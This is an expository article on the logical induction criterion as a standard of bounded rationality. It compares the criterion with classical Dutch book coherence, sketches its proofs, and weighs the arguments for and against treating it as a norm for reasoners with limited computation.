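# Asymptotic Non-Exploitability as a Standard of Bounded Rationality

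## Dutch books, limited reasoners and the logical induction criterion

Asymptotic non-exploitability is a proposed standard of bounded rationality, meaning good reasoning by a reasoner with limited time and computing power. The reasoner assigns probabilities to statements and revises them as it thinks for longer. It meets the standard if no practicable betting strategy can win unlimited money from it while risking only a limited amount. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed the exact form of the standard, called the logical induction criterion, for reasoning about mathematics. Whether the criterion is a good standard is disputed, and the dispute is easiest to understand by comparing the criterion with the older norm it weakens.

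### Dutch books

The older norm treats a probability as a price. Suppose a share in a claim pays one dollar if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who gives the claim probability 0.7 considers 70 cents a fair price for the share and is equally willing to buy or sell at that price. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each fair by the reasoner's own probabilities but together guarantee it a loss.

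Two bets can be enough to guarantee that a reasoner loses money. *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* (Talbott, 2008) gives an example in which a reasoner assigns probability 0.51 to a claim and 0.51 to its negation. A bookie sells it one share in each, for a total of 1.02 dollars. Exactly one share pays out, so the reasoner gets one dollar back and loses 2 cents either way. If both probabilities were 0.49, the bookie would buy the two shares for 98 cents and collect the dollar. The bookie can guarantee a profit this way unless the two prices add up to one dollar.

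Anyone whose probabilities break one of the probability axioms is open to a Dutch book. This general result is called the Dutch book theorem (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Dutch Book Arguments*). The axioms require that no probability is negative, that every logical truth has probability 1, and that when two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, which is roughly that nobody can make a Dutch book against probabilities that obey the axioms. The statistician Bruno de Finetti used the word "coherent" for probabilities that are safe from Dutch books. Because of the two theorems, the word has come to mean probabilities that obey the axioms.

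The Dutch book argument needs a further step to conclude that incoherent people are irrational. The claim has to be that incoherent probabilities expose a person to sure loss in a way that coherent ones do not. Incoherent people won't necessarily lose money, since they can decline to bet or never meet a bookie, and a bookie who took the other side of the same bets would hand them a sure gain. Some defenders of the argument therefore imagine a forced betting situation, in which the reasoner must post a price for every claim and an opponent chooses which side to take and how much to bet. The logical induction criterion uses essentially this set-up.

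### Logical omniscience

Coherence is demanding because of its clause about logical truths. Someone who knows a computer's program may still be unsure what it will print, for one of two reasons. The program's input may depend on a coin toss that nobody has seen, or the program may calculate whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, a calculation nobody has done. In the second case, the answer already follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so the reasoner can find it by thinking for longer, without observing anything new.

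Probability theory does not allow uncertainty about logical facts, as Garrabrant and colleagues show with a short derivation. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1+1=2" implies "the 87,653rd digit is a 7", because every statement implies a necessary truth. A claim must be at least as probable as any claim that implies it, so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1+1=2. The same holds for every theorem, however long its proof. This condition is called logical omniscience, which means knowing every logical consequence of what one believes.

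A bookie can guarantee a profit from a reasoner by knowing one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. Suppose the reasoner will buy or sell, for 10 cents, a share that pays $1 if the 87,653rd digit is a 7. This price seems sensible because there are ten possible digits. A bookie who has calculated the digit buys the share if it is a 7 and sells it if it is not. The reasoner loses 90 cents in the first case and 10 cents in the second, and the loss is certain in both cases because the digit is fixed.

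Coherence is an odd ideal for limited reasoners, because trying to get closer to it can make their judgement worse. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, points out that mathematicians who have not yet tested a very large number N for divisors will reasonably guess that it is prime with probability about 1/ln N. That guess is incoherent, since arithmetic already settles whether N is prime. If someone must post a price on a claim that is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, any price strictly between 0 and 1 exposes them to a Dutch book, while a blind guess of 0 or 1 might be right. So avoiding the sure loss means ignoring the evidence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. The reasoner also cannot look up which claims must be priced at 1, because no general procedure decides whether a sentence is a logical truth.

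Philosophers and statisticians saw the difficulty long before 2016. In 1950, I. J. Good proposed a weaker form of coherence that limited reasoners could satisfy. In 1967, Ian Hacking suggested weakening the Dutch book condition so that it would apply to what a person actually knows how to infer. In *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990), Eells called it very unrealistic to expect any scientist's degrees of belief to respond to all the logical facts, and wanted weaker axioms than the usual ones.

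A natural first repair is to enforce each logical constraint only after someone has proved it. This removes the impossible demand, but it gives no guidance on what to believe while a connection between two claims is suspected but unproved, which is when a mathematician needs probabilities. The logical induction criterion is an attempt to provide that guidance.

### Markets, traders and exploitation

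The criterion concerns sentences in a formal language, such as the language of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers). Time is divided into days, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on forever.

A *deductive process* is a computable procedure that releases more proved sentences each day. Formally, it is a sequence of finite sets $D_1 \subseteq D_2 \subseteq D_3 \subseteq \dots$, where $D_n$ holds everything released up to day $n$. In the standard example, $D_n$ is the set of theorems of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most $n$ characters. A community of mathematicians adding machine-checked proofs to a public database would also qualify.

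A *market* is an infinite sequence of the reasoner's probabilities, one list per day, treated as prices at which it will buy and sell. On day $n$ the market gives each sentence $\phi$ a price $P_n(\phi)$ between 0 and 1 dollar, and some program must be able to compute the whole sequence. The reasoner has to write out its probabilities to separate what it believes from what it could find out. For example, most people know at once that "1+1 is even", but with fourteen ones in the sum they have to count, and the answer is not among their beliefs until they do.

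A *trader* is a strategy that buys and sells shares in sentences each day at the market's prices. Its trades can depend on all prices up to and including that day's. If on day 7 it buys three shares of one sentence at 40 cents each and sells two shares of another at 30 cents each, it pays 60 cents net and keeps the position. Every such trade has zero value at the market's prices, just as every bet in a Dutch book is fair by the reasoner's own probabilities. A very simple trader compares the price of $\phi$ with the price of "not not $\phi$", buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, and trades more shares when the gap is wider.

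The quantities a trader buys and sells must vary continuously with the prices, because the scheme would fail otherwise. For example, a sentence can amount to "my price in this market is below 50 cents". It is true when its price is below 50 cents, so a trader profits by buying, and false otherwise, so a trader profits by selling. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents would profit at every possible price. A continuous trader has to pass from buying to selling through some price at which it does neither, and the market can settle there.

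A trader is *efficiently computable* if a program can work out its strategy for day $n$ in time that grows no faster than some polynomial in $n$ (such as $n^2$ or $n^{10}$). Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) make clear in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that polynomial time is a convenient choice but not an essential one. A narrower class of traders would give a less demanding criterion that faster algorithms could meet.

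It remains to say what it means for a trader to win. Many of its shares will be in sentences that nobody has settled, so their worth is still open. Define a world as an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. A world is plausible on day $n$ if it respects words like "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence in $D_n$ true. It need not be possible in any deeper sense: until the deductive process releases "1+1=2", there are plausible worlds in which 1+1=2 is false. A trader's *plausible net worth* is the value of its holdings, cash included, in any world not yet ruled out. Writing $T_i(P)$ for the trade on day $i$ and $W(\cdot)$ for value in the world $W$, the plausible net worths over all days form the set

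$$\Big\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i(P)\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ W \text{ plausible on day } n \,\Big\}.$$

The trader *exploits* the market if this set is bounded below and unbounded above. Its possible losses then never exceed some fixed amount, while its possible gains have no limit.

A market $P$ meets the **logical induction criterion** relative to a deductive process $D$ exactly when no efficiently computable trader exploits $P$ relative to $D$. A market that meets the criterion is a *logical inductor* over $D$.

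### A market stuck at 50 cents

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate exploitation with a market that prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, forever. A trader can exploit this market by buying one share a day. Suppose the deductive process releases "1+1=2" on day 100. The trader's plausible net worth, in dollars, is then as follows.

| Day | Shares held | Cash spent | Lowest plausible net worth | Highest plausible net worth |
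| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| 99 | 99 | 49.50 | −49.50 | +49.50 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | +50 | +50 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | +500 | +500 |

Up to day 99 there are plausible worlds in which every share is worthless. On day 100 those worlds stop being plausible, and from then on the trader gains 50 cents a day with certainty. It is never down by more than $49.50 and its winnings grow without bound, so it exploits the market.

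Small changes to the example show what counts as exploitation. If the market moved its price to a dollar permanently after a million days, the trader's profit would stop growing at 500,000 dollars, so this would not be exploitation. If the price only approaches a dollar, the result depends on how quickly it does so. With a price that is $1/2^n$ dollars too low on day $n$, the trader's total profit never reaches a dollar. With a price that is $1/n$ dollars too low, the total grows without limit, although the trader needs over 12,000 days to make its first ten dollars. The second market therefore fails the criterion, even though its price converges to the right value.

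A trader can also exploit a market without any of its shares ever paying out. Suppose the axioms prove "$\phi$ or $\psi$" but neither prove nor disprove $\phi$ or $\psi$ individually. A trader buys ten shares of $\phi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents, for 5 dollars. Once the deductive process releases "$\phi$ or $\psi$", in every plausible world at least one batch of ten is worth 10 dollars, so the trader is at least 5 dollars up. If the prices don't change, it can repeat the purchase forever.

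Exploitation resembles a Dutch book spread out over time, but it need not lose the reasoner money in every case, as a Dutch book must. The trader's winnings need only be unlimited in *some* plausible worlds, provided its losses are limited in all of them. For example, coherence allows a market to price a sentence at zero for ever if the axioms neither prove nor refute it. But a trader can pick up a free share every day, risk nothing, and hold $n$ dollars' worth on day $n$ in the worlds where the sentence is true. Those worlds remain plausible because the axioms never refute the sentence, so the market fails the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues present their criterion as a weakening of the Dutch book norm, which is fair overall, but on this point the criterion is stricter.

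### How the criterion relaxes the Dutch book norm

The logical induction criterion weakens de Finetti's standard in three ways. One is that it ignores every betting strategy that takes too long to compute, whereas de Finetti's bookie may know anything. The philosophers Kennedy and Chihara had already remarked in 1979, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that even a person forced to bet might safely post incoherent prices if making a book against them required knowing some very complicated logical truth. The criterion applies this idea as a general rule.

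This restriction alone would give the reasoner only limited protection, because a short program can have the 87,653rd digit of π written into it and trade on that digit every day with very little computation. The restriction does exclude a strategy that needs a new, hard fact every day indefinitely, such as one that bets on day $n$ about a calculation of $2^n$ steps that has no short cut.

The reasoner can lose money to the program with the digit written in and still meet the criterion, because only unlimited winnings count against it. A sure loss of 2 cents violates the classical norm, but the criterion lets the program win even a billion dollars from the reasoner while the price of the digit is wrong, as long as the price then becomes correct quickly enough for the winnings to level off.

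The remaining relaxation concerns what is judged. A Dutch book exposes a flaw in the probabilities that a reasoner holds at one moment. The logical induction criterion applies only to an infinite sequence of belief states, because exploitation is defined over all days. It therefore cannot determine whether a reasoner's probabilities are rational today, as the classical norm can.

A computable reasoner can meet the logical induction criterion. The main theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues is that for every deductive process, some computable market meets the criterion relative to it. There is therefore a computable logical inductor for Peano arithmetic, and for any other consistent theory whose axioms a program can list. The proof constructs an algorithm, LIA, which each day searches for prices at which a combination of traders can gain almost nothing. LIA is computable but far from efficient.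 The polynomial limit applies to the traders and not to the market, so LIA can use much more computing power than any single trader it has to withstand. Its inventors call it theoretically interesting and ultimately impractical.

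## The case for the criterion: many requirements from one

A computable reasoner can meet the logical induction criterion, but that doesn't show that it ought to. The two main reasons to think it should are an adapted Dutch book argument and the fact that many of the properties people already wanted in a limited reasoner follow from this one criterion.

The adapted argument has three premises:

1. If the prices a reasoner considers fair let an opponent take its money, there is a defect in its beliefs.
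2. Only opponents with feasible strategies matter, meaning strategies that an opponent could compute in a reasonable time.
3. Only unlimited winnings at limited risk show a standing defect. Smaller losses may just reflect facts that the reasoner has yet to learn.

A bounded reasoner is rational only if no feasible strategy can win unlimited money from it while risking a limited amount. This is the logical induction criterion when "feasible" means computable in polynomial time.

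The first premise alone would lead back to de Finetti's norm and to logical omniscience. The other two weaken the demand to one a limited reasoner can satisfy, and they could be wrong in two ways. If losing a large but finite sum also shows a standing defect, the criterion is incomplete, but rational reasoners still meet it. If unlimited losses need not be a defect, for example because they build up too late to matter to anyone, the argument fails. Most objections to the criterion claim that the third premise is wrong in one of these two ways.

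### Do betting losses show a fault in beliefs?

Losing money is a practical harm, and it isn't obvious why it should count against someone's beliefs. Joyce, in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, rejects the Dutch book argument as an epistemic justification of the probability axioms for this reason. Schwarz, in *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, knew of no satisfactory statement of the argument and tried to supply one. The worry is more serious for logical induction, because a trader can exploit a market without anyone losing money, for example by collecting free shares in a zero-priced sentence that nobody can settle.

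A common answer is that the bets only reveal an inconsistency. Skyrms, in *Coherence*, describes a bookie who values two contracts on a race at one ounce of gold each. A third contract pays exactly what the other two pay together, but the bookie does not value it at two ounces. The bookie has put two values on the same payoff, so a customer can make a Dutch book. The trader that exploits a difference between the prices of $\phi$ and "not not $\phi$" profits from the same fault.

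Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, thinks this answer still puts the fault in the wrong place, since valuing contracts inconsistently is a fault in someone's preferences. Agents with beliefs but no preferences would still have defective beliefs if they were more confident of P than of "P or Q". Christensen proposes instead that a degree of belief *sanctions* certain bets as fair. A confidence of 2/3 sanctions a bet at odds of 2 to 1, whether or not the believer would take it. If a set of beliefs sanctions each of several bets, and anyone can work out beforehand that the bets together guarantee a loss, the beliefs are defective. Christensen offers this as a principle that fits our intuitions about rationality and does not claim to prove it conclusively.

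The logical induction criterion needs something like this reading. Nobody has to trade with the reasoner, because the traders only test which bets its probabilities sanction. The reading also explains why a price of zero is wrong for a claim that nobody can refute. That price sanctions giving away any number of shares in the claim, so the reasoner is treating the claim as worthless when it has no grounds to rule it out.

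One difficulty that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises for "depragmatized" arguments of this kind is that beliefs sanction bets only in combination with preferences, so the fault might lie in the combination rather than in the beliefs. In a market, the link between beliefs and bets holds by definition, because the reasoner's probabilities are its prices. The criterion is then clearly a norm for prices, but applying it to beliefs assumes that beliefs should guide bets in the usual way.

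The other difficulty directly concerns mathematics. Someone may be 50% confident of a claim that must be either logically true or logically false, while knowing that 50 cents cannot be the right price. The best reply seems to be that 50 cents is fair between parties who are equally unable to work out the answer. But this reply depends on the second premise, so the first premise alone is not plausible for logical uncertainty.

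The criterion also faces an objection about time, because many traders profit by combining bets from different days. Christensen reports that critics of such arguments object that a person's beliefs on two different days need not agree. Someone who moves from 40% to 60% has changed their mind, and there may be nothing wrong with either opinion. Skyrms replies that the target is an "epistemic strategy", meaning a person's present beliefs together with a rule for revising them. In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani defends a version of the Dutch book argument that supports the probability axioms but not Reflection, the principle that one should endorse one's future beliefs in advance. The paper leaves open whether there is such an argument for the usual rule of updating on evidence.

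Skyrms's reply works better for a market than for a person. A market is a computable sequence, so a single program determines every future price and every revision. That makes the market literally an epistemic strategy, and one can sensibly ask whether the strategy as a whole is good. The drawback is that the verdict applies to the program, which can be at fault even if no single day's beliefs are.

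### Feasible opponents and unlimited losses

In a classical Dutch book, the bookie needs to know only the reasoner's probabilities. Losing to such a bookie suggests an internal fault in the reasoner, while losing to someone with better information about the world does not. Logical facts blur this distinction, because a bookie who has spent a year calculating a digit of π has done more computation than the reasoner but has made no extra observations.

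The blog post *Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments* explores one way to restore the distinction, by supposing that the bookie is as logically ignorant as the agent. The bookie can use only the contradictions that the agent's theorem prover has found so far, so the agent must respect every relationship it has already proved. This modest demand gives no guidance about relationships that the agent merely suspects. Polynomial-time traders are more dangerous, because some of them will happen to bet on a regularity that is real but unproved, and the reasoner must avoid being exploited by those as well.

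Polynomial time is only a convenient cutoff, so the second premise supports a family of criteria. The choice of cutoff still matters. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a market built to withstand only linear-time traders would lack some of the good properties.

As for the third premise, the criterion must allow some losses, because a program with an unknown digit of π written into it can always win something. A reasoner can lose a finite amount in the course of learning, but unlimited losses mean that it keeps losing money through the same mistake.

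The requirement of limited risk protects the reasoner from being unfairly judged exploitable. Suppose the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, and the reasoner sensibly prices it at 50 cents forever. After $n$ days, a trader that buys one share a day has a plausible net worth anywhere between $-n/2$ and $+n/2$ dollars. Its possible winnings are unlimited, but so are its possible losses, so it should not count as exploiting the reasoner.

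This premise adds something to the classical argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lehman and Kemeny allowed only a finite number of bets when they proved that coherent probabilities are safe from Dutch books. Exploitation involves an infinite series of bets. Someone could accept that a finite set of bad bets reveals a fault and still doubt that an infinite series does.

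### Seventeen requirements

The second reason for accepting the criterion doesn't depend on any of this. Researchers have never agreed on what would count as a satisfactory theory of logical uncertainty, so they have tended to list properties that a good reasoner should have. Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 of these desiderata from the literature, designed their algorithm, LIA, to satisfy two of them, and proved that formal versions of ten others follow.

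| Desideratum | What it requires | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computable approximability | A program can compute the probabilities and their revisions | Designed in |
| Approximate inexploitability | Nobody can run a Dutch book against the reasoner in practice | Designed in |
| Coherence in the limit | The beliefs that the reasoner approaches are coherent | Derived |
| Approximate coherence | Beliefs roughly respect logical relationships before any proof settles the claims | Derived |
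| Learning of statistical patterns | With nothing better to go on, probabilities match how often similar claims are true | Derived |
| Calibration | About 80% of the claims given probability 80% are true | Derived |
| Non-dogmatism | No extreme beliefs without a proof | Derived |
| Uniform non-dogmatism | Some probability for every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list | Derived |
| Universal inductivity | With enough time, predictions as good as those of an ideal, uncomputable predictor | Derived |
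| Approximate Bayesianism | Conditional probabilities that roughly obey Bayes' theorem | Derived |
| Introspection | Knowing what one knows | Derived |
| Self-trust | Expecting one's later beliefs to be more accurate | Derived |
| Gaifman inductivity | Becoming certain of a universal claim as one sees all its instances | Not met |
| Efficiency | Running fast enough for practical use | Not met |
| Decision rationality | Directing effort at the claims that matter for a decision | Not met |
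| Counterpossible questions | Sensible answers about what would follow if a theorem were false | Unclear |
| Use of old evidence | Letting long-known facts support a newly invented theory | Unclear |

Approximate coherence shows why coherence in the limit is not enough. Suppose a program's output for the input 7 cannot be both 0 and 1. A good reasoner would notice that these answers conflict before the program finished. But a reasoner could be 100% sure of both answers until then, correct itself once the program finished, and still be coherent in the limit.

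The derivations are good evidence for the criterion because most of these requirements are much older than it is, and so were not chosen to suit a theory about traders. Gaifman formalised coherence in the limit in 1964, Savage asked in 1967 that reasoners learn statistical patterns, and approximate coherence goes back at least to Good in 1950. But Garrabrant and colleagues did choose the formal versions, and some are weaker than the informal ones. For instance, they prove that among claims priced near 80%, the proportion that are true tends to about 80%, provided that this proportion converges. They also say that there is ample room to disagree about how well their algorithm achieves requirements that it meets only in the limit.

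No reasoner could satisfy the whole list, because computability, coherence in the limit and Gaifman inductivity cannot all hold at once. So an unmet requirement does not automatically count against the criterion.

### Why prices must settle down

To derive each property, one describes a trader that would profit from a market without it, which shows that such a market fails the criterion. The simplest case is the theorem that the price of every sentence converges to some final value.

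Suppose the price of $\phi$ never settles. Since it always lies between 0 and 1, there are a value $p$ and a margin $\varepsilon$ such that the price is below $p-\varepsilon$ infinitely often and above $p+\varepsilon$ infinitely often. A trader can buy a share whenever the price is low and sell it when the price is high. If the price keeps swinging between 30 and 70 cents, the trader makes 40 cents on each round trip. This strategy depends only on the prices, not on the truth or meaning of $\phi$.

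This sketch needs two changes to describe a legitimate trader. First, its trades must vary continuously with the price, so its purchases increase gradually from nothing at $p-\varepsilon/2$ to a full order at $p-\varepsilon$, and its sales increase in the same way on the other side of $p$. Second, it must limit the amount it puts at risk. A trader that bought whenever the price was low might buy 10 shares before the first upswing, then 100, then 1,000. It would profit on each batch, but the amount at risk would grow without limit, so it would not count as exploiting the market. The trader therefore never holds more than one share.

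Let $x_i$ be the price on day $i$, $t_i$ the number of shares the trader buys that day (negative if it sells), and $h_n$ the number it holds after day $n$. Its cash after day $n$ is

$$-\sum_{i\le n} t_i x_i \;=\; -p\,h_n+\sum_{i\le n} t_i\,(p-x_i)\;\ge\; -p+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\sum_{i\le n}|t_i| .$$

The inequality holds because the trader buys only when the price is at least $\varepsilon/2$ below $p$, sells only when it is at least $\varepsilon/2$ above, and never holds more than one share. Its losses therefore never exceed $p$ dollars. Its holding moves from 0 to 1 and back infinitely often, so the last sum grows without limit, and so does the trader's wealth in every plausible world. The market therefore fails the criterion.

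The criterion covers every efficiently computable trader, including one with the right values of $p$ and $\varepsilon$ written into it, so nobody has to discover those values.

The argument also allows for a fair amount of mind-changing. A reasoner may swing between 30% and 70% a thousand times and still meet the criterion. It fails only if swings of some fixed size continue forever, which is much harder to defend as an ordinary response to new considerations.

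Similar trades show that the final prices are coherent. For example, suppose that $\phi$ and $\psi$ cannot both be true, and that the final price of "$\phi$ or $\psi$" differs from the sum of their two prices. A trader can then buy whichever side is cheaper and sell the other, every day. *Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments* raises a difficulty from work on intuitionistic probability. Bets on an open conjecture may never pay out, and someone can prove "$\phi$ or $\psi$" without learning which is true. If only actual payouts count, a bookie can profit when the two prices add up to more than the price of "$\phi$ or $\psi$", but not when they add up to less. The logical induction criterion gives the full result because it values shares in every plausible world, whether or not they pay out. Anyone who thinks that only settled bets matter should conclude only that the two prices add up to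 no more than the price of "$\phi$ or $\psi$".

### Believing theorems before anyone proves them

Convergence requires only that the reasoner make up its mind. *Provability induction* is a more impressive result, because it requires the reasoner to get ahead of the proofs. Let $\phi_1, \phi_2, \phi_3, \dots$ be a list of theorems that a program can write out efficiently, however hard they are to prove. Then in any logical inductor

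$$P_n(\phi_n)\to 1 \quad\text{as } n\to\infty .$$

In other words, from some day onwards the reasoner is nearly certain of the $n$th theorem by day $n$.

Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms cannot prove this in general. Let $\phi_n$ be the claim that it outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input $n$. Each claim is easy to write down, and running the program proves it. If the run for input $n$ finishes on day $2^n$, the reasoner must come to believe $\phi_{100}$ or its successors about $2^{100}$ days before the deductive process confirms them.

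To see why, suppose that the price of $\phi_n$ on day $n$ is below $1-\varepsilon$ infinitely often. A trader buys one share on such a day, waits until the deductive process settles the claim, collects its dollar and buys again. It makes at least $\varepsilon$ each time and never risks more than a dollar, so it exploits the market. As before, the proper version phases its orders in. It also has to check whether a share has paid out, which could take too long for an efficient trader. So on day $n$ it spends only $n$ steps on each check and treats the share as unsettled until a check succeeds.

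The trader can profit extremely slowly. If the market prices every $\phi_n$ at 90 cents on day $n$, the trader's purchases on days 1, 2, 4 and 16 pay out on days 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. By then it has made 40 cents, and its next purchase pays out on day $2^{65{,}536}$. The proof requires only that the winnings have no upper limit. Garrabrant and colleagues chose this trader to make the proof easy, and they say a cleverer one would profit faster.

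They compare the reasoner to the mathematician Hardy, who checked formulas that Ramanujan produced without proofs. After enough of the formulas turned out to be right, Hardy had good reason to trust the next one before checking it. The reasoner similarly learns to trust the program that writes the list.

Provability induction rules out reasoners that are right in the end but useless before then. For example, a reasoner could price every sentence at zero until a proof appears, then raise the price to a dollar. It would eventually be right about every theorem, but the trader just described would make a dollar from it on every purchase.

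The same trader also accounts for statistical learning. Suppose that one in ten sentences on a list is true and that no efficient method can pick out a part of the list with a different proportion. Claims that some very distant digit of π is a 7 are probably like this. If the reasoner keeps pricing them below 9 cents, a trader that buys them gains at least a cent per share on average, so the price has to approach 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this theorem first and derive provability induction from it as the case where the proportion of truths is 100%.

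This suggests a general rule, which Garrabrant and colleagues give as the intuitive argument for their criterion. If the prices fail to reflect a pattern that some efficient method can identify, a trader can use that method to exploit them. The proofs show that the rule requires a pattern that a program can describe efficiently, prices that deviate from it by some fixed margin infinitely often, and a trader that can limit its risk while repeating the bet. When the pattern is too hard to compute, the rule does not guarantee that the reasoner will learn it.

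### In what sense is the criterion minimal?

It is tempting to call the criterion a minimal standard of rationality, but this could mean three different things.

The derivations show that any reasoner who meets the criterion has certain good properties. They don't show that the criterion is a *necessary condition* that every good limited reasoner satisfies. A good reasoner might be able to have those properties, or enough of them, without meeting it. The claim of necessity rests on the three-premise argument and is as secure as its premises.

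It could mean that the criterion is the *weakest condition that yields the other properties*. The 2016 paper doesn't show this either, and it is false for at least one property. Coherence in the limit already follows from inductive coherence, a much weaker and earlier condition that the paper mentions. Inductive coherence requires that the probability of a contradiction tend to 0, that prices converge along any efficiently computable list in which each sentence provably implies the next, and that the prices of three claims tend to add up to 1 when exactly one of them must be true. One could also weaken the criterion by requiring only that the traders used in the proofs can't exploit the prices. All ten properties would still follow, and there is no proof that this condition would be equivalent to the original.

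Finally, it could mean that the criterion is *modest enough for a computable reasoner to meet*. The paper does prove this, by constructing LIA. The result is substantial because some attractive proposals are beyond any computable reasoner. In 2013, Hutter and colleagues defined a desirable way of assigning probabilities to sentences, and Sawin and Demski showed the same year that no program can even approximate it. But because LIA is so inefficient, the result doesn't show that any realistic reasoner could meet the criterion.

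Garrabrant and colleagues say that the criterion "captures a portion of what it means to do good reasoning" under deductive limits, a more cautious claim than "minimal standard" suggests. They base this claim on the number of properties that follow from the criterion and on the analogy with Dutch book arguments for probability theory.

### The analogy with coherence

Defenders of the criterion can point out that coherence also permits bad reasoning. Someone who gives equal probability to every possible sequence of heads and tails has coherent beliefs, but after seeing a million heads in a row, they still think the next toss is 50% likely to be tails. Coherence also allows someone to give probability 0 to a claim that might well be true, and updating by Bayes' theorem can then never raise that probability. Most people who accept coherence as a norm know this and conclude that rationality requires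 more than coherence. By the same reasoning, the logical induction criterion could be a requirement of rationality even if some bad reasoners satisfy it.

In the long run, the criterion is stricter about absurd starting points. It rules out prices that are fixed at zero or tend to zero for any sentence that the axioms don't refute. A trader can set aside a dollar, buy one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. If the price tends to zero, the trader buys an unlimited number of shares for at most a dollar in total.

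The criterion also excludes the person who learns nothing from a million heads. A series of new symbols that the axioms don't mention can represent coin tosses, with one symbol for each toss. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's final probability for any finite sequence of results is at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability given by the universal semimeasure, the ideal predictor in the table. That predictor gives positive probability to heads coming up forever, so a logical inductor's final probability of $n$ heads in a row stays above some fixed positive number, however large $n$ is. The person who always gives heads and tails equal probability assigns $1/2^n$, which falls below any such number as $n$ grows.

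The analogy is also weaker than it looks. One can state the probability axioms without mentioning bets, and two theorems show that obeying them is equivalent to being safe from Dutch books. This equivalence is a large part of why the Dutch book argument seems to reveal something about belief. *Logical Induction* proves that the ten properties follow from non-exploitability, but it doesn't prove that a reasoner with those properties would be safe from exploitation. It also offers no set of axioms for limited reasoners that would play the same role as the probability axioms.

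## Any finite stretch of behaviour is allowed

Coherence permits a lot of bad reasoning, but a reasoner who prices a claim and its negation at 51 cents each violates it that same day. By contrast, a reasoner can post absurd prices for any finite number of days and still meet the logical induction criterion.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove this in a theorem they call closure under finite perturbations. If the prices of two markets, $P$ and $P'$, differ on only finitely many days, then $P$ meets the criterion if and only if $P'$ does. In their example, a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after someone completely ruins its beliefs on day 23 by setting the price of every sentence to zero.

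On day 23 this market gives away shares in "1+1=2". One trader can take a million and another can take a billion, so no single upper limit holds for every trader's winnings that day. But exploitation requires one trader whose own winnings have no limit, and each trader's finite order that day adds only a fixed amount to its winnings.

The theorem also qualifies one of the ten derived properties, non-dogmatism. Under Cromwell's rule, a reasoner assigns probability 1 only to logical truths and 0 only to logical falsehoods. A natural extension to mathematics is to avoid both values until a statement has been proved or disproved. Logical inductors do not obey this extended rule. A logical inductor may be certain for a while that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the other four, which is false. The criterion keeps prices away from unwarranted extremes only in the limit.

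### Why finitely many days make no difference

Suppose $P$ and $P'$ agree from day $N$ onwards, and some trader $T$ exploits $P$. The same trader may not exploit $P'$, because its later trades may depend on the early prices. For example, a trader might buy, every day, a number of shares of $\phi$ equal to the price of $\phi$ in dollars on day 1. If that price is 50 cents in $P$ and zero in $P'$, the trader buys half a share a day in $P$ and never buys anything in $P'$.

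Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by giving the trader "false reports" of the early prices. They copy $T$'s instructions to make a new trader, $T'$, but replace every reference to a price before day $N$ with $P$'s price on that day. $T'$ then buys and sells the same shares in the market $P'$ as $T$ does in $P$. It remains efficiently computable because its program can include the old prices as a fixed list.

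The two traders hold the same shares, so their net worths differ only by what they paid. Let $s_i(\phi)$ be the number of shares of $\phi$ that each buys on day $i$ (negative for a sale). From day $N$ onwards, the net worth of $T'$ minus the net worth of $T$ is

$$\sum_{i<N}\sum_{\phi} s_i(\phi)\,\big(P_i(\phi)-P'_i(\phi)\big).$$

This number is the same on every later day and in every plausible world. Two prices for one sentence can't differ by more than a dollar, so the gap in dollars is at most the number of shares traded before day $N$. If $T$ traded 1,000 shares in that time and is never down by more than 5 dollars, then $T'$ is never down by more than 1,005 dollars. Its possible winnings are still unlimited, so it exploits $P'$. The same argument works in the other direction, so either both markets can be exploited or neither can.

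The proof needs the old prices to fit into an efficient program. They fit for a market like LIA because it gives only finitely many sentences a price above zero on any one day. Without some such restriction the theorem would be false, because a single day's prices for infinitely many sentences could contain the answers to infinitely many hard questions, and traders could look them up on any later day.

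Garrabrant and colleagues use the theorem to prove that conditioning a logical inductor on a new axiom produces another logical inductor. Conditioning means dividing by the price of the axiom, which might be zero on a few days. They replace the price on those days, which closure under finite perturbations allows.

### A reasoner that starts on day $10^{100}$

The theorem allows any finite number of bad days. For example, a reasoner that prices every sentence at zero until day $10^{100}$ and from then on posts the same prices as LIA still meets the criterion, because LIA meets it and the two differ on only finitely many days.

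Even if a "day" lasted a nanosecond, fewer than $10^{27}$ days would have passed since the Big Bang, and the late starter would still be pricing both "1+1=2" and its negation at zero, ignoring every proof it received. A trader that took one free share of "1+1=2" each day would end up with roughly $10^{100}$ dollars, but its profits would level off once the late starter switched to LIA's prices, so the total would stay finite.

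The late starter also has all ten derived properties, since they follow from the criterion. Provability induction, for instance, requires that $P_n(\phi_n)$ tend to 1, and a limit doesn't depend on the first $10^{100}$ terms.

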